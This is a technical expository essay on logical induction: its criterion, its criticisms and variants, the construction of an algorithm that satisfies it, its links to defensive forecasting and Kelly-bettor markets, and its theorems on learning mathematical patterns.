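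Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, replied that Hacking had proposed nearly the same thing and that Eells had found it too weak. A rule that penalizes people only for conflicts among facts they already know gives them no reason to discover new ones. He also thought that mathematics has a standard of success that empirical reasoning lacks, because it is an objective matter which sentences are provable or refutable. Benson-Tilsen has the stronger argument when it comes to long computations. Leifer's rule lets a reasoner assign probability 0.9 to "this program prints 0" for every program in a long series, and keep doing so after thousands of them have printed 1. The logical induction criterion rules this out if the series is efficiently computable and the mistake never ends.

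Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the choice of polynomial time is arbitrary and not crucial to the definition. They chose it in the original paper because polynomial-time functions are convenient to combine. A stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give a less capable reasoner that runs faster.

A logical inductor for polynomial-time traders contains one for exponential-time traders, so the choice of complexity class also matters less than it seems to. According to *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, the prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on form the second inductor, where the nth day in the list is day 2^(2ⁿ). Suppose an exponential-time trader could exploit these selected prices. On day 2^(2ⁿ), its nth strategy takes less time than a polynomial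 in the day number. A polynomial-time trader could therefore copy it on those days, do nothing on the others, and exploit the full market, which is impossible. The converse fails, since a market that behaves well on the selected days may fluctuate forever on the days between.

A more basic worry is that, whatever the time limit, a trader with more computing power can still beat the reasoner. Suppose that no polynomial-time method predicts the 2ⁿ-th digit of pi, and that on day n the reasoner gives "the 2ⁿ-th digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. A trader with exponential time can compute the digit, buy a share for 10 cents when it is a 7, wait for the deductive process to confirm it, and repeat. It risks at most about 10 cents, and its profits can grow without limit. It seems odd to call the reasoner rational when a trader can exploit it this way.

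Every computable reasoner can lose to some computable bettor. With enough time, the bettor can run the reasoner's program, work out its prices in advance, and bet on sentences whose truth depends on those prices. If rationality required safety from all computable bettors, no computable reasoner would be rational. Losing to a bettor who can do a calculation that the reasoner can't do is also no sign of bad reasoning, so the standard has to be relative to some level of computing power.

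This reply would be more convincing if the reasoner and the traders had similar resources. The known logical inductors use far more time than any of the traders they withstand, so lack of time does not excuse a reasoner that could have computed the digit and didn't. The criterion is best read as a minimum standard. It specifies what a reasoner must not miss, but does not assess whether the reasoner has used its own time well.

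The criterion also doesn't constrain prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days leaves it a logical inductor, so its prices could be nonsense for the first billion days. A commenter in the online discussion *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* argues that long-run guarantees are encouraging only when the methods that have them also tend to do well in finite time.

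### Variants

Most parts of the definition can change without affecting the basic idea. Garrabrant and colleagues mention traders who see randomly drawn truth values instead of prices, with each sentence coming up true with probability equal to its price. They also point out that the sentences need not be mathematical. Some could describe the bits of a webcam image, so one reasoner could learn about both mathematics and the outside world. The original definition assumes a computable deductive process, but webcam data may not follow any computable rule. A natural adjustment is to give each trader the sentences released so far as input and allow it time polynomial in the day number and the total length of those sentences.

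Another variant addresses an odd consequence of the original definition. An adapted version of the coin-toss trader can exploit any coherent prices that never change. It tries every sequence of heads and tails in turn, selling its previous shares at the price it paid for them. The prices of the 2^m sequences of m tosses total $1, so at least one costs no more than 2^(−m) dollars, and a dollar spent on that one could be worth 2^m dollars. The prices of a logical inductor approach coherent values in the long run. If a reasoner could somehow start with those final values and keep them, it would fail the criterion, even though it would seem to have nothing left to learn from PA.

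Under one proposed fix, unlimited profits count only if they occur in a set of worlds with positive probability. If the tosses are fair, a coin has probability 0 of landing heads forever, so the trader's success in that world would no longer count. But the reasoner might then not have to reserve any probability for unbroken heads, and that requirement was an attractive feature of the stricter rule.

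### Claims that can be neither verified nor falsified

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that a logical inductor depends on a particular formal theory, such as Peano arithmetic (PA). It relies on whatever sentences its deductive process outputs, and doesn't explain why anyone should trust PA. They would like the reason to be that PA makes money in the market. They also object that the definition ignores the structure of the quantifiers "for every" and "there is", since its worlds only have to follow the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

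Their alternative is a market that settles bets without using proofs. Such a market can easily handle "Bob will die", because events will verify the claim if it is true. It can also handle "Bob is immortal", which events will falsify if it is false, by paying a dollar per share at once and requiring holders to return the money if Bob dies. But events can neither verify nor falsify "this program halts on every input", because no finite set of runs covers every input and no finite wait shows that a run will never end.

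Checking larger and larger finite ranges does not solve the problem. The claim "some number is at least as large as every number" is false, but it is true of the numbers up to 100, up to 1,000, or up to any other finite limit. A market that paid out on these finite versions would price the claim at a dollar forever.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh instead turn each claim into a game, adapting an idea of the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka. The holder of a share defends the claim, and an opponent attacks it. When the claim begins with "for every number", the opponent picks a finite set of numbers and the holder must defend the claim for all of them. When it begins with "there is a number", the holder picks a finite set and must be right about at least one of them. Play continues until only a finite calculation remains, whose result decides who gets the dollar. For "this program halts on every input",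 the opponent picks some inputs and the holder has to say how many steps the program takes on each. The price of a share is what traders will pay to play the holder's side.

A trader exploits this market if its cash, rather than its plausible net worth, is bounded below but not above. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh construct prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits and show that the price of each sentence converges. They also state that the price tends to $1 whenever the holder has a computable strategy that beats every computable opponent.

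This last result cannot be correct as stated if the prices are computable, although it would be an advance on logical induction. If a program halts on every input, the holder can win by running it on the inputs the opponent picks and counting the steps. If it doesn't, the opponent can win by picking an input on which it runs forever. The prices would therefore tend to $1 for programs that halt on every input and to $0 for all others. An algorithm could then follow the prices and eventually settle on the right answer for each program, which the computability result behind the Sawin-Demski theorem shows is impossible.

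The proof seems to have a gap because the rules allow a player to pass. An opponent who is going to lose can pass forever, so the holder never collects the dollar. A deadline would prevent this but also hurt honest players, because the holder may need an arbitrarily long time to find out how many steps a program takes.

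## An algorithm that satisfies the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm works with any deductive process and simulates a market in which every efficiently computable trader takes part. Of its three subroutines, Budgeter caps each trader's losses, TradingFirm combines all the budgeted traders into one, and MarketMaker sets prices at which that combined trader can gain almost nothing.

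### MarketMaker

MarketMaker takes a single trader's strategy for the day and searches for prices at which that strategy can gain very little in any world, including worlds that the proofs have already ruled out.

Suppose the strategy concerns one sentence, φ, and combines the orders of an optimist and a pessimist. At a price of p dollars, the optimist buys 2(0.7 − p) shares and the pessimist buys 0.4 − p, where a negative number means selling. Together they buy

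2(0.7 − p) + (0.4 − p) = 1.8 − 3p

shares. This is zero when p = 0.6, because the optimist then buys 0.2 shares and the pessimist sells 0.2. If φ is true, the optimist gains 8 cents and the pessimist loses 8 cents. If φ is false, the optimist loses 12 cents and the pessimist gains 12 cents. The combined strategy gains nothing in either case. The price is closer to 0.7 than to 0.4 because the optimist's orders respond twice as strongly to the price.

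If a strategy buys at every price, MarketMaker charges $1 per share, so the trader pays a dollar for something worth at most a dollar. If a strategy always sells, MarketMaker sets the price at zero. If a strategy buys at some prices and sells at others, it does neither at some price in between, because its orders vary continuously with the price.

This reasoning isn't enough for several sentences at once, because the orders for one sentence can depend on the price of another. Let φ cost p and ψ cost q, and suppose a trader buys q − 0.5 shares of φ and 0.5 − p shares of ψ. Both orders are zero when both prices are 50 cents, but setting the prices one at a time may never reach that point. If ψ starts at 60 cents, the trader buys φ at any price, so φ has to cost $1. The trader then sells ψ at any price, so ψ has to cost nothing. That makes the trader sell φ, whose price drops to zero, and then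 buy ψ, whose price rises to $1. Now φ has to cost $1 again, and the cycle repeats forever.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices for all the sentences exist together. It states that any continuous function from a cube to itself, in any finite number of dimensions, leaves at least one point where it is. A list of prices for k sentences is a point in a k-dimensional cube whose sides run from 0 to 1. Let P(φ) be the price of φ and T(φ) the number of shares the trader would buy at the listed prices. Garrabrant and colleagues use the function that replaces each P(φ) with

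max(0, min(1, P(φ) + T(φ))).

Adding shares to dollars gives the right fixed points, though it makes no economic sense. If the function leaves a sentence's price unchanged, the trader is either ordering no shares of that sentence, buying shares at $1, or selling shares at $0. None of these orders can make money in any world.

The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the fixed point, which may include irrational prices. MarketMaker therefore tries one list of rational prices after another until it finds one at which the trader's gain on day n is at most 2^(−n) dollars in every world. It can check this because the strategy involves finitely many sentences, so only finitely many combinations of truth values matter. The search always ends because any prices close enough to the fixed point meet this condition. The trader's gains over all days add up to at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1, so it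 cannot exploit the market.

### What continuity contributes

MarketMaker would fail against the trader that the definition excludes, which buys one share of φ when the price is below 50 cents and sells one when it is 50 cents or more. At 49 cents the trader gains 51 cents if φ is true, and at 50 cents it gains 50 cents if φ is false. Its possible gain is at least 50 cents at every price. From day 2 onwards, the limit on that gain is 25 cents or less, so MarketMaker would search forever for a price that meets it.

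A trader who shifts gradually from buying to selling does not cause this problem. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret the continuity requirement as giving traders only finite-precision access to the prices.

The trader who jumps at 50 cents can profit if the outcome depends on the price. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk, Takemura and Shafer discuss an example by the statistician Philip Dawid in which each event happens exactly when the forecaster has given it a probability below 0.5. Whatever the forecaster does, the jumping trader wins at least 50 cents every round. A forecaster who only has to withstand continuous strategies announces probabilities that approach 0.5. The forecasts just below 0.5 are always too low and the others always too high, but no continuous strategy can separate them sharply enough to profit.

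Forecasters can also handle discontinuous strategies if they choose their forecasts at random, as Vovk (2007) shows in *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*. Suppose the price of φ is equally likely to be 49.9 or 50.1 cents. The jumping trader buys at the lower price and sells at the higher one, so it gains only 0.1 cents on average, whether φ is true or false. This assumes that the truth of φ doesn't depend on which price comes up. A sentence about its own price would violate that assumption, so continuity is the more useful restriction for a reasoner with beliefs about itself.

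### Budgeter

If TradingFirm simply added all the traders together, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's unlimited gains. MarketMaker could then limit the total while a successful trader exploited the market. Budgeter prevents this by giving each trader a budget of b dollars, where b is a whole number.

Every day, Budgeter calculates the trader's net worth in each world that the proofs still allow. Suppose a trader with a $5 budget is $3 down in one of these worlds, and its new orders could lose another $4 there. Budgeter halves all of that day's orders, which limits the new loss in that world to $2. If another allowed world requires a larger cut, Budgeter makes that cut instead. From the next day on, it blocks all the trader's orders, because the original orders would have left the trader $7 down.

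The possible loss depends on the day's prices, which MarketMaker has not yet set. Budgeter therefore expresses the scaling factor as a continuous formula in those prices, so MarketMaker can still handle the scaled strategy.

A budget has no effect on a trader whose possible losses always stay below it. By definition, a trader that exploits the market has a limit on its possible losses, so a large enough budget doesn't change its trades.

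Budgeter is also the part of the algorithm that uses the deductive process. Suppose φ costs 90 cents and a trader with a $100 budget buys one share a day. While the shares could still be worthless, the budget covers 111 days of full purchases. If the deductive process proves φ within that time, Budgeter stops counting the shares as a possible loss, and the trader can keep buying as long as the price stays below $1.

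### TradingFirm

TradingFirm needs a list of all the efficiently computable traders, but no algorithm can decide in general whether a program runs in polynomial time. TradingFirm therefore pairs every program with every polynomial. For each pair, it runs the program on day n for at most as many steps as the polynomial allows. If the program outputs a valid strategy in that time, TradingFirm uses it, and otherwise the pair makes no trades that day. Every pair is then an efficiently computable trader, and the list includes all such traders.

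The kth trader joins the market on day k, so TradingFirm runs only finitely many traders on any day. Missing the first k − 1 days changes a trader's net worth by a limited amount and cannot stop it from exploiting the market.

TradingFirm makes a copy of each trader for every budget of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and multiplies the orders of the kth trader's copy with budget b by 2^(−k−b). The third trader's $2 copy, for example, trades at 1/32 of its normal size. Each trader has infinitely many copies, but on any given day all budgets above a certain size are too large to restrict the trader's orders. TradingFirm can calculate such a size and combine the orders of all the copies with larger budgets into one.

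A copy with budget b can lose at most b dollars before scaling, and so at most b × 2^(−k−b) dollars after it. These maximum losses add up to $2 over all values of k and b, so the scaled copies together can never lose more than $2 in an allowed world.

### Why no trader can exploit the prices

Each day, TradingFirm uses the past prices to compute its merged strategy, and MarketMaker searches from scratch for new prices in response to that strategy. The algorithm does not condition the old prices on the new proofs.

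Suppose the kth trader could exploit the resulting market. Then a copy of it with some budget b could exploit the market too. TradingFirm receives a fixed fraction, 2^(−k−b), of that copy's gains and loses at most $2 on all the other copies, so TradingFirm's possible gains would have no upper limit. But MarketMaker keeps TradingFirm's total gains below $1 in every world, so no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

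The argument also limits how much each copy can win. If a copy gains G dollars in an allowed world, TradingFirm gains at least 2^(−k−b) × G − 2 dollars there. That amount is less than 1, so

G < 3 × 2^(k+b).

For the 20th trader with a $10 budget, the limit is about $3.2 billion. A trader that detects a useful pattern may come much later in the list and have a far higher limit, so the algorithm may take a very long time to learn that pattern.

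### Running time and convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm has "abysmal runtime". They give no figure, because the running time depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and rational prices. MarketMaker's search alone makes the algorithm impractical. For a strategy that mentions 20 sentences, there are more than 10^40 lists of prices in whole cents, and MarketMaker may have to check each one against about a million combinations of truth values. Whole cents may also be too coarse, and finer prices would mean even more lists to check.

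Every logical inductor for PA needs more than polynomial time to compute its prices, so a better search wouldn't make the algorithm efficient in the sense that its traders are. If polynomial time were enough, an efficiently computable trader could compute the prices in advance and bet on sentences about them, as a bettor with enough time can do to any computable reasoner. The trader would not need a formula that jumps at 50 cents, because it would already know each price. It would exploit the market by waiting for the deductive process to confirm each bet before making the next.

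Garrabrant and colleagues also expect a trade-off between running time and how quickly prices settle, but they leave its size as an open problem. They prove that no computable function can take any theorem and any margin and return a day after which the theorem's price stays within that margin of $1. With such a function, an algorithm could decide whether any sentence is a theorem. It would search for a proof while also searching for a price that falls outside some margin after the day the function returns for that margin. One of the two searches would always succeed, because a logical inductor's price for a sentence that isn't a theorem settles below $1. No algorithm can decide which sentences are theorems of PA, so the function cannot exist.

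Searches in December 2026 found no sharper bounds on running time or convergence, and no machine-checked version of the construction in a proof language such as Lean. At least one working implementation exists, the open-source package *Logical induction in Python*, whose developer put simplicity ahead of efficiency. In its toy example, the prices after the first update are $1 for "the sky is blue" and $0 for "the sky is blue or the sky is green", although the first sentence implies the second. After the second update, the two prices are swapped. The criterion allows this because it doesn't constrain prices on the first few days.

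### Defensive forecasting and Kelly bettors

MarketMaker closely resembles an earlier method, defensive forecasting, in which a forecaster chooses probabilities to stop a known bettor from winning. *Predictions as statements and decisions* traces the method to a lemma by Leonid Levin and a betting version that Akimichi Takemura obtained in 2004. In the version by Vovk and colleagues, a bettor announces how many tickets it will buy at each price, the forecaster names a price, and the outcome determines whether the tickets pay. If the bettor's orders vary continuously with the price, the forecaster can use the same rule that MarketMaker uses for a single sentence to keep the bettor's capital from ever growing.

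*Defensive forecasting for linear protocols*, by Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues, likewise needs a fixed-point theorem for forecasts with many components. It uses the Schauder-Tikhonov theorem, which extends Brouwer's to infinitely many dimensions, and calls the single-event result "mathematically trivial".

The quality of the forecasts depends on which bettor the forecaster has to defend against. Vovk and colleagues consider one who checks only that the forecasts are right on average. The forecaster can defend against this bettor by announcing 1 whenever past forecasts have been too low in total and 0 whenever they have been too high. These forecasts are useless, even though their total error never exceeds 1.

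A more demanding bettor checks whether events given a probability near 0.3 happen about 30% of the time, and does the same for every other probability. When Vovk and colleagues simulated 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the forecasts designed to withstand this bettor were almost identical to those from Laplace's rule. They then added 1,000 zeros, and the forecasts fell fairly quickly, whereas Laplace's rule would still have given a probability of about 1/4 after the last one. TradingFirm extends this idea to every pattern that an efficiently computable trader can check.

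Defensive forecasting does not need Budgeter's calculations across possible worlds, because the outcome settles each bet before the next round. A logical inductor has to keep trading before proofs settle its earlier bets, and some of its sentences will never be proved or refuted.

Garrabrant and colleagues also describe their work as extending the prediction markets studied in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012). A Kelly bettor stakes the fraction of its wealth that maximizes the expected logarithm of its wealth. If all participants bet this way, the price at which supply equals demand is the average of their probabilities, weighted by wealth. For example, if a bettor with two thirds of the money assigns a probability of 0.7 and a bettor with the remaining third assigns 0.4, the price is 0.6, as in the example of the optimist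 and the pessimist.

If the event happens, the more confident bettor's share of the money rises from 2/3 to 7/9. Bayes' rule gives the same result if the shares are treated as probabilities that each bettor is right. If each bettor then assigns a new event the same probability as the first, the new price is about 0.63, so the market has learned from the outcome even though no bettor has changed its beliefs.

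Beygelzimer and colleagues measure accuracy by log loss, which is ln(1/p) when the forecaster gave probability p to what happened. For any sequence of outcomes, the market's total loss exceeds that of a bettor who starts with a share w of the total wealth by at most ln(1/w). With 100 bettors who start with equal wealth, the market's total loss is at most about 4.6 more than the best bettor's, however many rounds they play. The logical induction algorithm has no comparable guarantee for how quickly it learns a theorem.

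### How traders differ from experts

Like an ordinary ensemble method, the Kelly market combines the predictions of many experts and gives more weight to those with better records. Solomonoff's prior has the same structure, with programs as the experts. Every expert in such a method has to predict the events in question, whereas a trader in a logical inductor does not have to.

Suppose the ten possible values of the 87,653rd digit of pi have prices that add up to $1.10. A trader that uses only the fact that a digit has exactly one value can sell one share in each. It collects $1.10 and will owe $1, so it gains 10 cents without predicting the digit. Its orders also push the total back towards $1. Another trader might use only the fact that sevens make up about a tenth of the digits, and correct the price of a seven. Neither trader could serve as an expert on all sentences about pi, but the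 market's prices can reflect both facts.

This is possible because traders see the market's prices, which already reflect everyone's orders, including their own. An expert in a standard ensemble predicts without seeing the combined forecast, so it cannot correct that forecast. Garrabrant and colleagues think using such small pieces of knowledge is one of the main reasons the method works. They point out that the algorithm has no built-in understanding of arithmetic. If someone numbers the basic sentences of PA and connects the algorithm to a theorem prover, it receives only information such as "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true".

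They also suggest trying the approach on a limited subject, with a selection of very fast traders and a standard approximation method in place of MarketMaker's exhaustive search. Such a program would lose the guarantee that no polynomial-time trader can exploit it. They leave it to experiments to determine whether it would learn useful logical patterns.

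## What a logical inductor learns about mathematics, and how slowly

Garrabrant and colleagues prove their main theorems for every logical inductor, not only for the one they construct. In each proof, they suppose that the prices lack some desirable property, then describe an efficiently computable trader that could therefore exploit the market. The traders described here act at sharp price thresholds to keep the arithmetic simple, whereas those in the proofs shift their orders gradually over a narrow range of prices, as the definition requires.

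### Convergence and coherence

As n grows, the price P_n(φ) of every sentence φ approaches a limit, written P_∞(φ). If the price instead kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy a share at 40 cents or less and sell it at 60 cents or more, gaining at least 20 cents each time whether or not φ is true.

The trader has to limit its holdings, though. If it bought 10 shares before the first rise, 100 before the second and 1,000 before the third, it would profit from every round, but its possible losses would have no limit, so it would not count as exploiting the market. The trader in the proof never holds more than one share. The theorem means nobody can troll a logical inductor forever, no matter what order a computable deductive process releases its proofs in.

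The limiting prices are also coherent relative to PA. Gaifman showed that this requires only that theorems settle at $1, sentences PA refutes at $0, and "φ or ψ" at the sum of the prices of φ and ψ when PA proves that they cannot both be true. If a theorem's price settled at 95 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then gain 5 cents a day by buying one share each day. If φ and ψ settled at 30 and 40 cents but "φ or ψ" settled at 75 cents, a trader could sell "φ or ψ" for 75 cents and buy φ and ψ for a total of 70. Once the process has released the proof that φ and ψ exclude each other, the payouts cancel in every allowed world and the trader keeps 5 cents.

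The quality of a logical inductor's prices before sentences are proved or disproved matters more than either of these results. Demski's 2012 procedure is also coherent in the limit, and a reasoner who gives every sentence probability 0 until its proof appears will eventually be right about every theorem too.

### Learning a pattern before the proofs arrive

Consider a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, although PA cannot prove this as a general claim. PA can still prove it for any particular input by tracing the program's run. Let φ_n be the sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2", and suppose its proof takes 2ⁿ days to appear. The deductive process will then confirm φ_100 on about day 10³⁰.

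A logical inductor can become confident in theorems long before they are proved. The provability induction theorem applies to any list of theorems φ_1, φ_2, … that a program can write out efficiently, however hard they are to prove. It guarantees that P_n(φ_n), the price of φ_n on day n, approaches $1 as n grows. If this price kept dropping to 90 cents or less, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, and repeat. It would never risk more than a dollar and would gain at least 10 cents per purchase. The same argument works for any other price below $1.

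Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved formulas from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before finding a proof.

"Logical Induction" says that an inductor learns such a pattern "in a timely manner", meaning that for any margin, however small, there is some day N after which the price of the nth sentence, φ_n, on day n is within that margin of the right value. Matching the nth sentence to the nth day makes little difference, because the sentences φ_1, φ_4, φ_9 and so on also form a list that a program can write out efficiently, so the inductor eventually prices φ_(n²) well by day n. The same holds for any polynomial in place of n². Another theorem guarantees that once the inductor has learned the pattern, the price of φ_n stays close to the right value on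 every day after day n.

The definition puts no limit on N, but the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct limits each trader's winnings, which suggests how long the delay could be. Suppose a trader that reinvests its profits is 20th in the algorithm's list and has a budget of $1. Its gains can't reach 3 × 2^21 dollars, or about $6.3 million. Buying at 90 cents multiplies its money by 1.11 each time, so it would need about 150 purchases to reach that limit. But each purchase ties up its money until a proof arrives. If it buys φ_10 on day 10, it has to wait until day 1,024, and its next purchase ties up the money until day 2^1024. After 150 purchases, the day number is a tower of exponentials about 150 levels high. Other traders may push the price up sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

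The inductor "outpaces" the deductive process in days, not in computing time. The known algorithm is so slow that running the program on input n would probably take less time than computing the prices for day n. The theorem is more impressive for programs whose running time grows faster than the inductor's own. It holds however long the proofs are, so for these programs the inductor reaches a confident answer long before anyone could finish the run.

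### Relationships between sentences

The three claims that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n are not all theorems, so provability induction does not determine their individual prices. But exactly one is true, and the sum of their prices on day n approaches $1. As with the ten possible values of a digit of pi, if the sum kept rising above $1.05, a trader could sell one share of each and keep at least 5 cents after paying out $1 on the true claim.

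The general theorem covers any linear relationship that a program can write out efficiently. If exactly three sentences in each group of seven are true, the seven prices eventually total about $3, even while nobody can tell which three. If an error in one program always makes a second program output 0, the price of "the second program outputs 0" is eventually at least as high as the price of "there is an error in the first program", to within a shrinking margin.

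In the discussion below Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield argued that analogies are central to mathematicians' confidence in conjectures, and the mathematician Mike Shulman asked whether a logical inductor could detect them. Benson-Tilsen replied that it could in one sense. If a program can efficiently list two sequences of hard sentences, and the nth sentences of each usually have the same truth value, a logical inductor learns to use one sequence to assign probabilities to the other. Shulman found this interesting but doubted that many real analogies match up sentence by sentence. His doubt seems right, because an analogy between two theories often helps with a single important conjecture, which gives the inductor no long list to learn from.

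### Digits that look random

Let φ_n now be the sentence "the 2ⁿ-th digit of pi is a 7". The list φ_1, φ_2, … is pseudorandom with frequency 10% if a tenth of its sentences are true and no efficient rule can pick out an infinite subset in which a different proportion are true. The rule may use the market's prices as well as the sentences. If the list is pseudorandom, the price of φ_n on day n approaches 10 cents.

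If the price kept falling to 5 cents, a trader could buy at that price whenever it had no unsettled shares. About one share in ten would pay a dollar, so the trader would gain 5 cents per share on average. The trader doesn't have time to search all the released proofs every day, so it uses a quick check that may find a proof late but never reports one that hasn't been released.

Garrabrant and colleagues state this result informally for "the nth digit of pi". Strictly speaking, the result doesn't hold for that example, because a program can compute the nth digit in time polynomial in n. A trader could therefore compute the digit on day n, and the inductor would learn to price the claim near $0 or $1. Their formal version uses digits in positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows much faster than 2ⁿ.

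The theorem also assumes that the digits are pseudorandom. In 2016 Yuan noted that nobody had proved that pi is normal in base 10, which would imply that each digit appears a tenth of the time in the long run. Pseudorandomness requires more, since the frequencies must also hold under every efficient rule for selecting digits. If some efficient rule predicts the 2ⁿ-th digits better than chance, a logical inductor's prices will not stay at 10 cents.

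### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims it considers 80% likely turn out to be true. In any efficiently computable list of sentences that PA can decide, some may be priced by a logical inductor between 79 and 81 cents on their day. If there are infinitely many of these and the proportion that are true converges, its limit is between 79% and 81%. If the limit were 60%, a trader could sell a share of each for about 80 cents, pay out an average of 60 cents and keep about 20 cents per share.

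However, the proportion of true sentences may never settle. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a list that comes in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in a block makes the same claim about whether one very distant digit of pi is even. If the digits are unpredictable, a stronger version of the pseudorandomness theorem shows that the inductor prices each sentence at about 50 cents. But each completed block makes up more than 90% of the list so far, so more than 90% of the sentences then share one truth value. At the end of a block, the inductor therefore looks badly calibrated even though its prices were sensible.

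Calibration is also easy to fake. A forecaster whose 80% claims come true too rarely can improve its record by assigning 80% to some claims it is certain are true. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result: no efficient rule can select a sequence of sentences whose prices stay biased, provided the proportion of true sentences in the sequence converges. That condition isn't needed if a polynomial-time program can determine whether each selected sentence is true before the inductor has to price the next one.

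### Sentences that PA leaves undecided

If PA can neither prove nor refute φ, the limiting price of φ lies strictly between $0 and $1. Garrabrant and colleagues call this non-dogmatism. If the price fell towards $0, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on, without spending more than a dollar in total. PA never refutes φ, so φ is true in some allowed world every day, and in that world the trader's shares are worth a dollar each. The number of shares grows without limit, so the trader exploits the market. If the price rose towards $1, a trader could sell in the same way.

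The theorem applies only to the limiting price. On a given day the inductor may price an unproved sentence at $0 or $1, but it corrects this later, whereas an agent that updates by conditioning can never raise a probability of 0. The more complex the sentence, the closer its limiting price may be to $0 or $1. If the shortest program that outputs φ has k bits, the limiting price is at least C × 2^(−k) dollars from both values, where C is a positive constant that is the same for all sentences.

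Each φ_n about the slow program is a theorem, and the inductor comes to price it near $1 by day n. But PA can't prove that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, so the price of that general claim stays below $1 forever by some fixed amount. A logical inductor therefore lacks Gaifman inductivity, the property of becoming certain of a universal claim after seeing every instance.

No computable method can have this property and also be coherent in the limit. If one could, its prices would converge to $1 for every sentence that follows from PA together with all the true claims of this kind, and to $0 for every sentence they refute. An algorithm could then follow the prices and eventually settle on the right answers, which computability theory rules out. The Sawin-Demski theorem gives a similar result under weaker assumptions about coherence.

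Given an efficiently computable list of programs that never halt, a logical inductor learns by day n to doubt that the nth program will halt within 2ⁿ steps, or within any other computable limit. Provability induction applies because "the nth program runs for more than 2ⁿ steps" is a theorem for every n. In practice, this doubt may be nearly as useful as certainty that the programs run forever.

### Infinite theories and the universal semimeasure

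If a program can list some sentences that are jointly consistent with a logical inductor's axioms, the limiting price of "the first n are all true" never falls below some fixed positive amount, however large n is. This is stronger than non-dogmatism about single sentences, which would not be enough to learn a theory with infinitely many axioms. For example, if a reasoner starts with pure logic and gives each axiom of set theory an independent probability of 1/2, the first ten axioms together have probability 1/1,024, and all of them together have probability zero.

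A similar theorem compares logical inductors with Solomonoff's prior, which mathematicians call a universal semimeasure. The prefix "semi" reflects the fact that a program may stop printing, so the probabilities of the possible next bits can add up to less than 1. Let M(σ) be this prior's probability for a finite string of bits σ. Now add new yes-or-no symbols to the language of PA, with no axioms about them, and let P_∞(σ) be the limiting price of the claim that their values begin with σ. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a positive constant C such that, for every string σ,

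P_∞(σ) ≥ C × M(σ).

Suppose no such constant existed. Then for any factor, such as 1,000, some strings would be priced at less than a thousandth of their value under M, and a trader could find them because a program can approximate M from below. A dollar spent on these strings would buy shares worth more than $1,000 on average under M, and so at least that much in some allowed world.

If the new symbols represent the frames of a video or the results of an experiment, the limiting prices therefore predict them almost as well as Solomonoff's prior does. Their total log loss is greater by at most ln(1/C), however long the data run. The limiting prices also improve on Solomonoff's prior, which gives probability zero to the set of complete, consistent extensions of PA, by giving the corresponding set positive probability. No algorithm can compute these limits exactly, so the theorem gives no guarantee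 about predictions on a particular day.

### Conditioning a logical inductor

Conditioning works much better for a logical inductor than for the agents that Demski showed could be trolled. Choose a sentence ψ that is consistent with PA, and replace each day's price for φ with

P_n(φ and ψ) / P_n(ψ).

The new prices form a logical inductor for PA with ψ as an extra axiom. Early prices may be so incoherent that the ratio exceeds 100%, so the definition caps it there. For instance, if "φ and ψ" costs 12 cents and ψ costs 1 cent, the uncapped ratio is 1,200%.

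To see why the theorem holds, suppose "φ and ψ" costs 20 cents and ψ costs 50 cents, so the conditional price of φ is 40 cents. A trader can buy one share of "φ and ψ" and sell 0.4 shares of ψ, at no net cost. If ψ is false, both are worthless and the trader breaks even. If ψ is true, the trader gains 60 cents when φ is true and loses 40 cents when φ is false, as if it had bought φ for 40 cents. So if a trader could exploit the conditional prices, another trader could copy it and exploit the original market.

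The theorem also allows the inductor to condition on one more axiom each day. So conditioning a logical inductor for pure logic on the axioms of PA, one at a time, produces a logical inductor for PA, whose prices converge. Demski's trolled agents also condition on a growing list of sentences, but they start with a fixed prior, while the inductor's underlying prices keep changing because traders correct them every day.

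### One conjecture on one day

These theorems all concern limits or infinite lists. A mathematician usually wants to know how likely one conjecture is, given what is known today, but the criterion does not constrain that probability.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor remains one after any finite number of its price lists are changed. Suppose someone replaces the first billion lists with nonsense, and a trader exploits the altered market. A second trader could place the same orders in the original market by writing the altered prices into its formulas as constants. After the first billion days, the two traders make identical trades at identical prices, so their net worths can differ by only a limited amount. The second trader would therefore exploit the original market, which is impossible because no trader can exploit a logical inductor.

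The Riemann hypothesis is a good test case because in 2016 mathematicians already had plenty of evidence for it but no proof. Suppose a deductive process eventually releases a proof. The criterion allows the hypothesis to have any price on every day before that. It requires only that the price approach $1 in the limit. A reasoner who assigns 0 to everything until it is proved also meets this requirement. The hypothesis belongs to many efficiently computable lists of theorems, but this doesn't help, because the inductor may not have learned any of those patterns by the time the proof arrives.

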